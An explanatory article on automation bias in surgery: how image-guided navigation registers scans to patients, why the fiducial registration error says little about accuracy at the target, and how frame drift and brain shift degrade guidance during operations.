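# Automation bias with image-guided navigation and AI guidance in surgery

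## How does surgical guidance work, and what counts as automation bias?

In image-guided navigation, a computer tracks a surgical instrument and shows its position on a scan of the patient. Surgeons use it where the anatomy that matters is out of sight or only millimeters from something they must not hit, mainly in the spine, the brain, the sinuses and the base of the skull. *Image-Guided Navigation in Spine Surgery* (Wilson, Fontenot and colleagues, 2024) dates the first use of modern navigation on the spine to 1994. It also cites a large set of patient records in which the share of spinal fusions with navigation rose from 0.38% in 2010 to 10.76% in 2017. Some newer systems also draw hidden anatomy over the surgeon's view or use AI to mark structures in the video, and others hold or stop the instrument.

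All of these systems are sometimes wrong, meaning their guidance differs from the true anatomy or position by enough to matter for the surgical step. The display often looks no different when this happens, so a surgeon may follow it without checking further. Researchers define automation bias as relying on an automated aid instead of checking other available evidence, which leads to error when the aid is wrong. Whether a particular injury fits that definition depends on what the surgeon could see and check at the time.

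### From the scan to the screen

In brain tumor surgery, for example, the patient has an MRI scan before the operation, and software combines the slices into a three-dimensional volume on which the surgeon can outline the tumor and nearby vessels. The surgeon still needs a way to match points on the patient to points in that volume.

In the operating room, the team fixes the patient's head in a holder and attaches a reference frame to the holder. *ReMIND*, a database of images from brain tumor operations, describes a frame with four reflective spheres. An infrared camera detects the spheres from two angles, and a computer triangulates their positions. As long as the frame doesn't move relative to the head, the team can turn the table or move the camera and the scan will stay aligned with the patient.

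The next step is registration, in which software computes the alignment between the scan and the patient's body on the operating table. In the *ReMIND* operations, the team got a rough fit by touching the root of the nose and the outer corner of each eye with a tracked pointer. They then collected a dense set of points across the skin, and the software refined the fit against the skin surface in the scan. Other teams use fiducials, which are markers or landmarks they can locate on both the scan and the patient. *Perioperative management for invasive brain–computer interface implantation under surgical navigation* describes a case in which a technician touched the center of each scalp marker while an assistant clicked the matching icon on the screen. The software needed at least four such pairs. *Neuronavigation. Principles. Surgical technique* calls for at least six markers, and ideally 12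 to 15, at different heights and not all in one line.

The computation itself is simple to state. Given points $p_i$ on the scan and their partners $q_i$ on the patient, the computer looks for the rotation $R$ and the shift $t$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \lVert R\,p_i + t - q_i \rVert^2$$

Skin points collected as a cloud have no known matches on the scan, so the software commonly pairs each one with the nearest point on the scan surface, solves for $R$ and $t$, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The system can measure the mismatch left at the fiducials (the fiducial registration error, or FRE) but usually not the mismatch at the point where the surgeon is working (the target registration error, or TRE).

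The surgeon should now check the result by hand. In *Neuro-oncological augmented reality planning for intracranial tumor resection*, the investigator first touched recognizable landmarks on the skin to see whether the screen showed the pointer in the same places. The investigator then moved the pointer around the head, watched the slices on an external screen, and drew the tumor's borders on the skin. *Automatic Image Registration Provides Superior Accuracy Compared with Surface Matching* also reports accepting a registration only after verifying it on anatomical landmarks. This check is important because it compares the display directly with the patient instead of relying on the computer's own measure of fit.

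After registration, the camera tracks the spheres on the instrument as well as those on the frame. The software calculates where the instrument's tip is relative to the frame, then uses the registration to find the matching point in the scan. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, a paper on spinal navigation, describes how the system computes the registration once, stores it, and reuses it as new tracking data stream in. The tip on the screen therefore moves smoothly with the surgeon's hand even if the stored registration is no longer accurate.

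Tracking can also fail visibly. Tzelnick, Rampinelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *Skull-Base Surgery* that a person or tool between the camera and the spheres can disturb optical tracking. Electromagnetic systems use a magnetic field around the head and need no clear line of sight, but large metal instruments can distort their readings.

The surgeon usually sees the scan in three planes, with the instrument marked in each, and often a three-dimensional model alongside. In *Association of Image-Guided Navigation With Complete Resection Rate*, a trial in rectal cancer, the screen showed the tumor in green, the ureters (the tubes from the kidneys to the bladder) in yellow and the vessels in red and blue. The pointer moves in real time, but the images of the anatomy behind it were normally taken earlier, sometimes days earlier. The surgeon also has to look away from the patient to read the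 screen and then mentally transfer the position to the wound, which Tzelnick and colleagues regard as a significant disadvantage.

Spinal surgeons use much the same process, though many scan the patient on the operating table. At their hospital, Wilson and colleagues put small metal screws into the bony ridge at the back of the spine before this scan. The screws show up brightly on the images, so during the operation the surgeon can touch one with a navigated instrument and check whether the display shows the instrument's tip on the screw. Wilson and colleagues found the screws easier to judge by eye than natural bony landmarks.

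### Four kinds of guidance

The tracked pointer in the brain operation only finds the instrument's position, and the surgeon still makes every decision and every movement. In *Automation in Surgery*, a 2009 survey of German surgeons, Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues nevertheless class it as partial automation, at a low to medium level, because the surgeon hands over one part of the task, locating the instrument, which used to depend on anatomical knowledge and, in their words, "a little bit of guesswork".

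An augmented-reality overlay is computer graphics of anatomy or targets drawn on the surgeon's view of the patient, either on the monitor of an endoscope (a thin camera inside the body) or in a headset. This means the surgeon doesn't have to look at a second screen. The overlay still depends on a registration, though, and the computer must also know where the endoscope or headset is pointing, which adds another alignment that can be off. Some products show the graphics beside the live video instead of on it. Tzelnick and colleagues describe one, used in 134 operations at the front of the skull base, that tracks the endoscope and can show a matching three-dimensional reconstruction. Surgeons said it helped them understand how vital structures lay in relation to each other, but the study did not measure its accuracy.

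Other systems use AI to label anatomy in live video. Developers train a neural network on frames in which experts have outlined the structures. During an operation, the network colors the same structures, or zones where cutting is safe or dangerous, on the live video. Such a system can work from the video alone, without a scan or registration. Its characteristic error is therefore a wrong label, such as marking the main bile duct as the duct that the surgeon means to cut, while a navigation system's is a position that is off by some number of millimeters.

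Guidance systems also differ in what they give the surgeon. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, point out that navigation shows where an implant is, while an AI system may recommend where it should be. Their editorial is mostly about diagnosis and planning, but the distinction also applies to video, where a label on a duct is information and a green patch that means "safe to cut" is close to advice.

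Finally, some systems stop or steer the instrument. Wilson and colleagues call these active systems and give robotic arms and drilling guides as examples. The surgeon plans a path on the scan, and the device resists movements away from it. A related design, which researchers have tried in simulated ear surgery, cuts power to a drill when its tip reaches a border marked on the scan. If the registration is off, the device holds the instrument to the wrong line or lets the drill run past the true border. The surgeon's job shifts toward supervision, with fewer chances to intervene before a position error leads to a wrong movement.

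### Automation bias, complacency and two types of error

The vocabulary comes from research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment. In a 1997 paper that much of the later work builds on, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use of automation from misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a helpful system, often after too many false alarms. The term "automation bias" is slightly older. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues credit it to a 1996 work by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka.

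Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the research program that she and Mosier ran, distinguishes two errors that it can produce. In surgical terms:

- A commission error is acting on wrong guidance despite available evidence against it. The screen shows the drill clear of a nerve, the bone looks and feels wrong for that position, and the surgeon drills on.
- An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the system did not signal it. A proximity alarm stays silent because nobody outlined a vessel on the scan, and the surgeon does not react to the pulsing wall in plain view.

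Complacency is a related concept, in which the operator trusts the automation enough to stop monitoring it properly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental studies, reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice. Researchers differ on how to separate it from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, whereas Skitka and the 2010 review count both commission and omission errors as results of automation bias. The broader definition suits surgery better because a display can mislead by what it omits as easily as by what it shows. It makes sense to reserve "complacency" for the lapse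 in monitoring, whether or not it leads to an error.

One of Skitka's experiments illustrates these definitions. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flying task, tracking a target, watching gauges and responding to points on a map, with 100 events in all. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid was fallible but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, and all but one followed it at least once.

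Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it when reliable instruments contradicted it. We can infer little about surgeons from the rates, because the participants were students in short sessions with nothing at stake. The finding more relevant to surgery is that the aid improved average performance while introducing new errors.

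### When an injury counts as automation bias

Skitka could be confident that she was measuring bias because her task included evidence that the automation was wrong. In an operating room, such evidence may not exist. An injury under wrong guidance shows automation bias only if evidence against the guidance was available and the surgeon failed to seek or use it. If there was no such evidence, the device or the procedure was at fault.

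Two surgeons could have displays that are both off by 5 mm. One is working at the base of the skull, and the screen shows the pointer's tip in an air space while it is resting on bone. Carrying on regardless is a commission error. The other is deep in the brain, where tumor and healthy tissue look alike and there is no landmark within reach to check the display against. That surgeon may injure the patient just as badly, but the injury would not be evidence of automation bias.

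"Available" has to include evidence that was one step away, such as a landmark the surgeon could have touched again or an X-ray the team could have taken on the spot. Deciding what else to include is a matter of judgment, and people who look back on a case knowing the outcome will tend to include too much. The words "seek or use" also cover two different lapses, which are never looking for other information and noticing it but discounting it in favor of the machine. Skitka's later experiments were designed to tell these apart. Siding with the display is not in itself a lapse, because surgeons use navigation partly to correct their own sense of position, which can mislead them. A surgeon who notices a conflict, repeats the landmark check and then goes with the screen has used the evidence, even if the screen turns out to be wrong.

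| Guidance | How it can be wrong | Evidence that may contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked pointer | The tip on the screen is millimeters from the real tip | A bony landmark or marker screw within reach |
| Augmented-reality overlay | The drawn vessel or tumor edge lies beside the real one | Any spot where the drawing and the real structure are both visible |
| AI labels on live video | The software colors the wrong structure or leaves one unmarked | The picture without labels, further dissection, a colleague's opinion |
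| Instrument that stops or steers | The drill runs past the true border, or the arm holds a wrong line | The feel of the bone, the view of the wound, a fresh X-ray |

### An invented calculation

Guidance can cause errors and still be a good idea. The following numbers are invented and only show how the quantities fit together. Suppose that surgeons make a serious error in 5% of operations without guidance and in 1% with correct guidance. Guidance is wrong in 2% of operations. Surgeons catch half of these cases and then do as well as they would have without guidance, and every miss causes an error. In 10,000 operations this gives:

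| | Operations | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance correct | 9,800 | 98 |
| Guidance wrong, surgeon catches it | 100 | 5 |
| Guidance wrong, surgeon misses it | 100 | 100 |
| Total with guidance | 10,000 | 203 |
| Total without guidance | 10,000 | 500 |

The error rate falls from 5% to about 2.0%, so guidance more than halves errors. Yet about half of the errors that remain come from wrong guidance. If $w$ is the share of operations in which guidance is wrong, the error rate is

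$$0.01(1-w) + w(0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 1) = 0.01 + 0.515w$$

which reaches 5% when $w$ is about 7.8%. Beyond that point the surgeons would do better without the system.

The result depends heavily on how often surgeons notice a wrong display. If they caught nine in ten, the error rate would be about 1.3%, and guidance would help until it was wrong in almost 30% of operations. If they caught none, the error rate would be about 3.0% and the break-even point about 4%. Two of the assumptions are also crude. Assuming that every missed wrong display causes an error probably overstates the harm, since a display that is slightly off will often do no harm even if nobody notices. The calculation may also understate the harm when surgeons do notice, because one who abandons navigation halfway, with the opening already planned around it, may do worse than one who never had it.

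The 100 misses may not all be cases of automation bias, because the calculation does not separate surgeons who will have had contrary evidence in front of them from those who will have had none.

Clinical comparisons usually report only total complications with and without guidance. Tzelnick and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of endoscopic sinus surgery in which the odds of any complication with navigation were 0.58 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.92). This result could occur if guidance is almost never wrong, or if it is wrong fairly often but surgeons catch most of the errors.

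## Why can a system report good accuracy and still point to the wrong place?

Many navigation systems show an error in millimeters once registration is complete. This figure usually measures how closely the fiducials on the scan line up with those on the patient. Alignment can be much worse at the surgical site, away from the fiducials, so it is a natural mistake to take a small figure as a sign that the pointer will be accurate there.

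### Three errors and two formulas

The problem starts with locating the fiducials, because nobody can mark them on the scan or touch them on the patient with perfect precision. The fiducial localization error (FLE) is the distance between a fiducial's recorded and true positions. According to *Registration Metrics*, part of a University College London course, FLE is unknown, and engineers can only estimate it by measuring repeatedly.

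Engineers calculate FRE, the mismatch left at the fiducials after registration, as a root-mean-square distance. TRE, the mismatch at the target, depends on where the target is. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, derived an approximate expression for the TRE to expect at any given point. *Fiducial detection and registration for 3D IMRT QA with organ‐specific dose information*, a paper on checking radiotherapy doses, credits Fitzpatrick and colleagues with both of the formulas that engineers now use:

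$$\langle \mathrm{FRE}^2 \rangle = \left(1 - \frac{2}{N}\right)\langle \mathrm{FLE}^2 \rangle$$

$$\langle \mathrm{TRE}^2 \rangle \approx \frac{\langle \mathrm{FLE}^2 \rangle}{N}\left(1 + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{d_k^2}{f_k^2}\right)$$

The angle brackets mean an average over many registrations with the same setup, and $N$ is the number of fiducials. The sum runs over the fiducials' three principal axes, which are perpendicular lines through their center along the directions in which they are most and least spread out. For each axis $k$, $d_k$ is the target's distance from the axis and $f_k$ is the fiducials' root-mean-square distance from it.

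In the first formula, $1 - 2/N$ is the average fraction of the squared error that remains after the software fits the fiducials. $N$ fiducials in three dimensions have $3N$ coordinates, each with its own error. The software adjusts six quantities to set the rotation and shift, which on average removes $6/(3N)$, or $2/N$, of the squared error. In the second formula, the $1/N$ appears because the shift is an average over all the fiducials. The terms with $d_k$ come from errors in the rotation. A slightly wrong rotation makes little difference at the center of the fiducials but moves distant points a long way, and the rotation error is larger when the fiducials are close together.

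Suppose there are four fiducials and FLE is 1 mm. The expected FRE (strictly, the square root of the expected squared value) is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71 mm, wherever the target lies. TRE is 0.5 mm for a target at the center of the fiducials. For a target three times as far from each axis as the fiducials typically are, the bracket is $1 + \frac{1}{3}(9+9+9) = 10$, and TRE is $\sqrt{10/4}$, or 1.58 mm. Markers grouped on the forehead and a tumor near the back of the head create roughly this situation.

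Suppose someone records all four fiducials 3 mm too far to the left. The software shifts the whole scan by 3 mm to match. The fiducials fit as well as before, so FRE does not change, but the target is displaced by 3 mm in addition to its random error.

| Setup, with a random FLE of 1 mm | FRE | TRE at the center | TRE at the distant target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fiducials | 0.71 mm | 0.50 mm | 1.58 mm |
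| 15 fiducials, equally spread out | 0.93 mm | 0.26 mm | 0.82 mm |
| 4 fiducials, all 3 mm off in the same direction | 0.71 mm | 3.04 mm | 3.39 mm |

In the middle row, adding fiducials improves the registration but raises the expected FRE, because a rigid alignment can't follow 15 sets of random errors as closely as four. A team that compared the two setups by FRE would choose the less accurate one. The second formula also explains the usual advice against putting markers in a line. The markers would then be almost on the axis along that line, so $d_k^2/f_k^2$ would be very large for a target off to one side, even though the markers themselves might fit very well.

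A shared 3 mm error could easily happen. The scalp can slide over the skull as the team positions the head and move all the markers on that part of the skin. A pointer with a badly calibrated tip also adds an error at every fiducial. If the surgeon navigates with the same pointer held the same way, this error cancels out, but it reappears with a different instrument or grip.

*Registration Errors, Terminology and Interpretation*, an interactive tutorial for programmers, demonstrates the shared error using four fiducials with no other error. Moving all four in the same direction leaves FRE at zero but produces a large TRE. Moving half of them one way and half the other produces a large FRE but a small TRE, so FRE can be alarmingly high even when the target is almost exactly where the display shows it.

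### Why FRE and TRE are uncorrelated

The formulas describe averages. In an individual patient, an unusually low FRE does not indicate an unusually low TRE. Fitzpatrick (2009) showed this in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, first with an approximate proof and then with computer simulations of the exact problem.

Four fiducials, for example, have 12 coordinate errors between them. Some combinations of those errors look just like a small rotation or shift of the whole set. The software cannot distinguish them from a real rotation or shift, so they go into the registration and become target registration error (TRE). The remaining error is fiducial registration error (FRE). If the original errors are random, independent and normally distributed, FRE and TRE are statistically independent, so measuring one gives no information about the other.

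Fitzpatrick's proof assumes a given system with a given level of normally distributed FLE. It holds "to first order", meaning that the errors are small compared with the distances between fiducials. *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants* reports the same lack of correlation for what it calls realistic classes of FLE, regardless of the target's position or the number of fiducials. A shared error like the 3 mm shift breaks the assumption that errors are independent, but this only makes FRE less informative, because the shift adds to TRE without changing FRE.

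The assumption of a given level of FLE is more important. Suppose one technician locates markers to within 1 mm and another to within 3 mm. The second technician's FRE and TRE will both be about three times as large, so the two errors will be correlated across the two technicians' patients. Fitzpatrick concludes that the goodness of fit gives no information "whatever" about accuracy for a particular patient, but this seems too strong if nobody knows how carefully the team located that patient's markers. A high FRE is then some evidence of a high FLE, though weak evidence if there are only a few markers. With four markers, the standard deviation of the squared FRE across registrations is 58% of its average, even if FLE stays the same.

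*Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?* (Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues, 2021) describes a teaching program in which students place markers and watch both errors change. In 205 simulated registrations, TRE rose slightly with FRE, but the rise was not statistically significant. Thompson and colleagues treat it as an illusory pattern that students can rule out with a significance test. The rise may be real, because the program draws a new FLE for each target, and many of the 205 registrations reused the same target with one more marker. By contrast, the TRE predicted from FLE and the marker layout was significantly related to the actual TRE. The marker layout and how precisely the team can locate the markers are therefore better guides to TRE than how well the markers fit.

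### How surface matching goes wrong

Surface matching doesn't pair marked points on the head with the same points on the scan, so an error that slides the collected points along the surface barely changes the fit. On a perfectly round head with a radius of 90 mm, turning the scan by 3 degrees would move the surface sideways by almost 5 mm, yet every point would still lie exactly on it. On a real head, points collected on the nose and brow largely prevent this sliding, while points from the smooth part of the scalp do much less.

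The software can also produce the wrong alignment. If the rough alignment it starts from is poor, it pairs many points with the wrong part of the surface, and each repetition refines that wrong match. It stops when no small change reduces the residual, even though a very different alignment might fit better.

Even the best possible fit will be off if the skin has changed shape since the scan. Mongen and Willems (2019), in *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration*, list causes including slack facial muscles, the breathing tube, the patient's position and pressure from the pointer. In *Automatic Image Registration Provides Superior Accuracy Compared with Surface Matching*, researchers later fitted the surface-matching points from 14 patients to a scan from the operating room instead of the earlier MRI. TRE improved by 2.8 mm on average.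 The points were the same, so much of the original error probably came from the outdated skin surface.

Mongen and Willems compared surface matching with adhesive markers in 11 patients before brain surgery. They put one extra marker on the scalp near the planned opening and left it out of both registrations. After each registration, they touched the extra marker with the pointer and measured how far off the display was. The average error was 2.49 mm with adhesive markers and 5.35 mm with surface matching, which was worse in every patient. On one of the navigation systems, the surgeon could add a second set of points meant to improve the surface match. Doing this in four patients increased the error each time, by 1 mm on average, although with so few patients this could be chance (p = 0.06).

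TRE increases when the matched surface is small or one-sided. *Toward surface-based registration of a virtual preoperative cutting guide onto the mandible* (2026) matched a planned cutting guide to the lower jaw and measured TRE at 30 locations. The median was 4.05 mm with the whole surface exposed, 6.10 mm with the teeth and the area around them, and 7.10 mm with the teeth alone, where one location was off by 12.05 mm. This fits the TRE formula, since the teeth are close together and much of the jaw is far from them. Fitzpatrick argues in a later review that surface matching, like markers and head frames, ultimately relies on aligning points, so its errors follow similar patterns.

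### What the displayed figure means

*Comparative study of application accuracy of two frameless neuronavigation systems* (Paraskevopoulos et al., 2010) reports that most systems display the root-mean-square deviation of the registration (FRE, or its equivalent for surfaces), which surgeons often use as feedback on accuracy. Paraskevopoulos and colleagues began the study because they had seen systems report good values after surface registration when the true accuracy was poor.

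The StealthStation, a widely used system made by Medtronic, gives an "estimation of registration accuracy" after registration with markers. The name suggests a prediction of TRE. Mongen and Willems compared this estimate with the error they measured in seven patients and found practically no relationship (R² = 0.04, p = 0.67). With so few patients, they could have missed a fairly strong correlation. They also measured the error at only one point on the skin, and an estimate for the whole head might match the error better at other points. But they cite several earlier studies that also found no correlation, and the mathematics gives good reason to expect none for registration error alone.

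After surface matching, some systems instead show the distance from the pointer to the skin in the scan. Mongen and Willems consider this of little value because it measures the error in only one direction. If the scan is shifted 5 mm sideways across the forehead, the pointer will still appear to touch the skin and the distance will be close to zero. Running the pointer over the scalp and watching it follow the surface on the screen has the same weakness.

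Accuracy figures from laboratory tests can also mislead. *Influence of surgical position and registration methods on clinical accuracy of navigation* reports errors of 1 to 2 mm in tests on model heads, but these tests leave out how the patient's position and the pins of the head clamp distort the skin. How much error is acceptable depends on the operation. Mongen and Willems note that a surgeon planning the opening over a tumor at the surface of the brain can tolerate more error than one passing a needle into a small, deep lesion. Taleb, Guigou and colleagues (2023), in *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck*, put the limit at about 2 mm for needle procedures of this kind and 0.5 mm for cochlear implants.

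There is little direct evidence on how surgeons interpret these figures. Fitzpatrick assumes that a low FRE reassures them, and Thompson and colleagues say that many students and users of guidance systems struggle to interpret FRE, but neither paper tested this in surgeons. Thompson and colleagues did have students play a game in which they registered a scan, chose a safety margin and destroyed a simulated tumor. Students lost all their points if any tumor remained and some if they destroyed healthy tissue. Each student played 20 rounds. The program showed the actual TRE in the first four rounds and one of four other statistics, including FRE, in the rest.

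Scores were highest when students knew the actual TRE, which surgeons don't know. Students who saw only the expected FLE more often left some of the tumor behind, perhaps because they mistook the error in locating a marker for the error at the target. None of these differences was statistically significant, and there were only 100 rounds. Researchers could use this kind of game to study whether a reassuring FRE leads surgeons to operate with less margin or check less often, but these results don't show whether it does.

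### Gross mistakes and landmark checks

Fitzpatrick advises surgeons to stop using goodness of fit to judge an individual patient's registration. FRE can still reveal gross mistakes, however, such as a loose marker or two markers that the technician has swapped. His proof covers small random errors, not mistakes of this kind. Suppose the four markers in the earlier example are evenly spaced and one of them is 10 mm out of place. FRE rises from its usual 0.71 mm to between 3 and 4.5 mm, depending on the direction of the displacement. The team would be right to stop and look for the cause.

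I think the reply is correct, but it justifies using FRE only as an alarm.

A high fiducial registration error (FRE) is a reason to repeat the registration, but a registration is not trustworthy just because its FRE is low. Repeating it until FRE falls below a threshold will eliminate the error from a loose marker, but once only small random errors remain, further repeats lower FRE without improving accuracy at the target.

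Removing the marker that fits worst is also risky unless something is visibly wrong with it. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer found that registration is generally least accurate near the markers that fit best. A marker far from the others strongly affects the computed rotation, so the software fits it closely, including its random error. A marker near the middle affects the rotation less and fits less closely, although registration around it is more accurate. Deleting a sound marker because it fits poorly lowers FRE but leaves fewer markers to average out random error.

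The surgeon learns more by touching a landmark, because this measures TRE directly, at least at that spot. Mongen and Willems call pointing at several targets and judging the distances "the only sensible assessment". The landmark should be one the software did not use for registration, since touching the same markers again mostly remeasures FRE. It should also be recognizable in every direction, like the corner of an eye or a small bony ridge, so that a sideways shift is visible.

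Landmarks near the target give a better check because TRE varies with location. In the four-marker example, a landmark at the center of the fiducials would typically be off by 0.5 mm, while the distant target was off by 1.58 mm. A surgeon who checked only the bridge of the nose could approve a registration that was three times worse at the back of the head. Landmarks on bone are also better than landmarks on skin, just as bone screws are better markers, because skin can move. If the scalp has slid along with the markers, a spot on the same patch of scalp will still match the display, and the error will show only when the pointer touches the skull.

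These checks have limits. The surgeon can't locate a landmark perfectly either, so a disagreement of a millimeter or two may come from the check itself. Taleb and colleagues note that many facial landmarks are out of reach when the patient lies on one side or face down. There may be no landmark to touch near a deep target, and Mongen and Willems warn that good agreement at the surface does not guarantee accuracy at depth. But when a suitable landmark is within reach, a surgeon who skips the check because the screen shows 0.7 mm is relying on an automated figure in place of better evidence. The registration figure also stays the same if someone later knocks the reference frame, but the surgeon can touch the landmark again later in the operation.

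## How does navigation become wrong during an operation?

A registration that was accurate at the start of an operation can be several millimeters off an hour later. The system may still track the instrument perfectly, but it shows the instrument's position on a scan that no longer matches the patient. This can happen because the reference frame has moved relative to the skull, which displaces everything on the display together. The brain can also move inside the skull, in which case the display is still right for bone but wrong for the tissue the surgeon is cutting.

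### When the frame or the head moves

The camera tracks the frame, not the skull. If someone leans on the frame and pushes it 5 mm to one side, the camera detects the same change as if the whole table had moved, so the software moves the scan with the frame. The display still looks normal. A head that slips in its clamp has the same effect. Tilting the frame can be worse than pushing it, because the error grows with distance from the frame. A one-degree tilt puts the display off by about 5 mm at a target 30 cm away.

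Stieglitz, Fichtner and colleagues (2013), in *The silent loss of neuronavigation accuracy*, measured how much accuracy navigation loses in ordinary use. They checked it in 55 consecutive patients at set stages of the operation, using points on the head holder and on bone. The initial error, at the root of the nose, averaged 2.9 mm. Attaching the surgical drapes reduced accuracy by a further 2.7 mm on average, attaching skin retractors by 1.2 mm, and cutting the window in the skull by 1.0 mm. The loss also grew with time, from 1.3 mm after 30 minutes to 4.4 mm after five and a half hours. The losses do not simply add up, perhaps because successive displacements point in different directions and partly cancel. Brain shift cannot explain these losses, since neither the holder nor the skull moves with the brain.

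Draping causes the largest loss of accuracy of any single stage, and this loss comes just after the main check. Teams usually check the registration on the face or scalp before the drapes go on. The drapes then cover most of those landmarks, so the surgeon can no longer repeat the check in the same places.

Most of the slow drift evidently doesn't come from the head moving inside its holder, which was the obvious explanation. Stieglitz, Morawietz and colleagues (2014) tested that explanation in *Modification of the Mayfield headholder frame to enhance neuronavigation accuracy* by attaching the reference directly to the pins that press on the skull. In ten patients, the average error still rose from 2.87 mm at the start to 5.52 mm after six hours, and they concluded that the cause must lie elsewhere in the system. The study was small and compared these patients only with earlier operations,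 so it can't exclude a small benefit from the new holder.

### How the brain moves

The brain floats in cerebrospinal fluid, which supports most of its weight. While the skull is closed, turning the head shifts deep brain structures by only about 1 mm, according to *In vivo measurement of human brain material properties under quasi-static loading*. Once the surgeon opens the dura, the tough membrane under the skull, fluid drains away and the brain starts to sag.

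The loss of fluid can be abrupt. *Epilepsy surgery, vision, and driving* describes operations in which surgeons used navigation to reach the temporal horn, a fluid-filled chamber deep in the side of the brain. When they entered it, so much fluid escaped that the brain shifted too far for them to keep using navigation.

The brain can also swell. *Importance of Veins for Neurosurgery as Landmarks Against Brain Shifting Phenomenon* reports that this sometimes happens soon after the dura is opened, and that carbon dioxide levels, anesthetics and drugs such as mannitol affect the volume of blood in the brain. But *Intraoperative Imaging Modalities and Compensation for Brain Shift in Tumor Resection Surgery*, a review, found no significant correlation between brain shift and mannitol dose, carbon dioxide pressure or change in fluid volume. These factors may still matter in a given patient, but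 surgeons can't predict the size of the shift from the anesthetist's records.

Removing the tumor leaves a cavity, and the surrounding tissue falls into it. Nabavi, Black and colleagues (2001), in *Serial intraoperative magnetic resonance imaging of brain shift*, tracked brain movement in 25 patients, each with at least four MRI scans during surgery. The brain's surface moved throughout the operation, mainly under gravity. Deeper tissue moved mostly while the surgeon was removing the tumor, in ways they found hard to model.

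According to *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma*, the brain's surface moves an average of 4.6 mm after the dura is opened, and the deep edge of the tumor moves an average of 5.1 mm. In other series, the surface moved 6 mm to 1 cm on average. The review of imaging methods gives maximums of 10 to 13 mm after dural opening and almost 24 mm after tumor removal.

The deep edge of the tumor usually matters most to the surgeon, because tumor is hardest to tell from healthy brain there. Nimsky (2000), in *Quantification of, visualization of, and compensation for brain shift*, measured 64 patients with MRI during surgery and found that the deep edge had moved more than 3 mm in 66% of them, and that the brain surface had moved by up to 24 mm. Hastreiter, Rezk-Salama and colleagues (2004), in *Strategies for brain shift evaluation*, report the same two figures in 32 patients with gliomas (tumors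 that grow from the brain's supporting cells). Nimsky was on both teams, so the two series probably share patients and should not count as independent confirmation.

*Investigation of intraoperative brain deformation* (1998) found that the midline and the hemisphere opposite the operation deformed very little. On the side of the operation, the deformation was largely in structures within 1 cm of the tumor or other lesion, or gravitationally above the surgical site. A surgeon who checks the display against anatomy far from the tumor may therefore find that it fits well, even though it is out of date near the tumor.

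### What a landmark check can miss

Touching a landmark on the skull with the pointer is a good way to check whether the frame has moved. Many teams drill a few tiny holes around the planned opening and record their positions, so that they can touch them again later and, if necessary, use them to re-register the patient. Re-registering can't recover accuracy lost before the team recorded the holes. Checking the holes also doesn't detect movement of the brain, so the pointer will still match every hole exactly if the cortex has sunk by 1 cm.

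Blood vessels on the cortex are a better test once the dura is open, because they move with the surface, but the deeper brain may not have moved with them. In *Measurement and analysis of brain deformation during neurosurgery*, Hartkens, Hill and colleagues (2003) compared MRI scans from the start and end of surgery in 24 patients. Deep structures had deformed as well as the surface, and the main direction of deformation was not always that of gravity. They concluded that an algorithm that uses only surface movement will not always predict the movement at the lesion.

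Hastreiter and colleagues call surface and deep deformation "uncorrelated". That is probably too strong for tissue just below the cortex, which can follow the surface closely while moving less far, but it is a reasonable caution about the deep edge of a tumor. A match at the surface vessels is weak evidence that the display is right several centimeters down, though a mismatch there is good evidence that something is wrong.

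However, if an ultrasound probe is on the instrument table, even a surgeon working at the deep edge can use it to check the display, and not doing so could count as automation bias.

### New scans, ultrasound and deformation models

The most direct remedy for brain shift is to scan the patient again. Nimsky loaded new MRI scans into the navigation system during 14 operations and reports that this made the system reliable again. MRI during surgery also shows leftover tumor, but it needs a specially equipped operating room, lengthens the operation and is available in few hospitals. A new scan starts to go out of date as soon as the surgeon resumes work, so Nabavi and colleagues argue for repeated scans.

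CT in the operating room is better suited to correcting a displaced frame or a poor initial registration. The navigation system can track the scanner, so it can align the new images with the patient without anyone touching markers, and errors are often below 1 mm. CT shows bone very well but distinguishes soft tissue less clearly than MRI, so a new CT can restore alignment with the skull while the preoperative MRI of the brain remains out of date.

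Ultrasound is cheap and quick enough to repeat at any stage. The surgeon sweeps a tracked probe over the brain, and software slides and turns the preoperative MRI until it fits the ultrasound. The difficulty is that the images are grainy, cover only the tissue near the opening and look very different from an MRI. Gerard, Kersten-Oertel and colleagues (2021), in *Brain Shift in Neuronavigation of Brain Tumors*, review 22 papers on the method. One of them, by Riva and colleagues, measured the error before and after a rigid correction at three stages:

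| Stage of surgery | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening the dura | 5.9 mm | 2.7 mm |
| After opening the dura | 6.2 mm | 4.2 mm |
| After removing the tumor | 7.5 mm | 6.7 mm |

The correction removed more than half of the error at the first stage and about a tenth at the last. A rigid correction can only move the whole scan without changing its shape. Before the dura is open, much of the error probably comes from the registration or the frame, and moving the scan fixes it. After tumor removal, the brain has bent and partly collapsed, so no single movement of the scan can align it with the whole brain.

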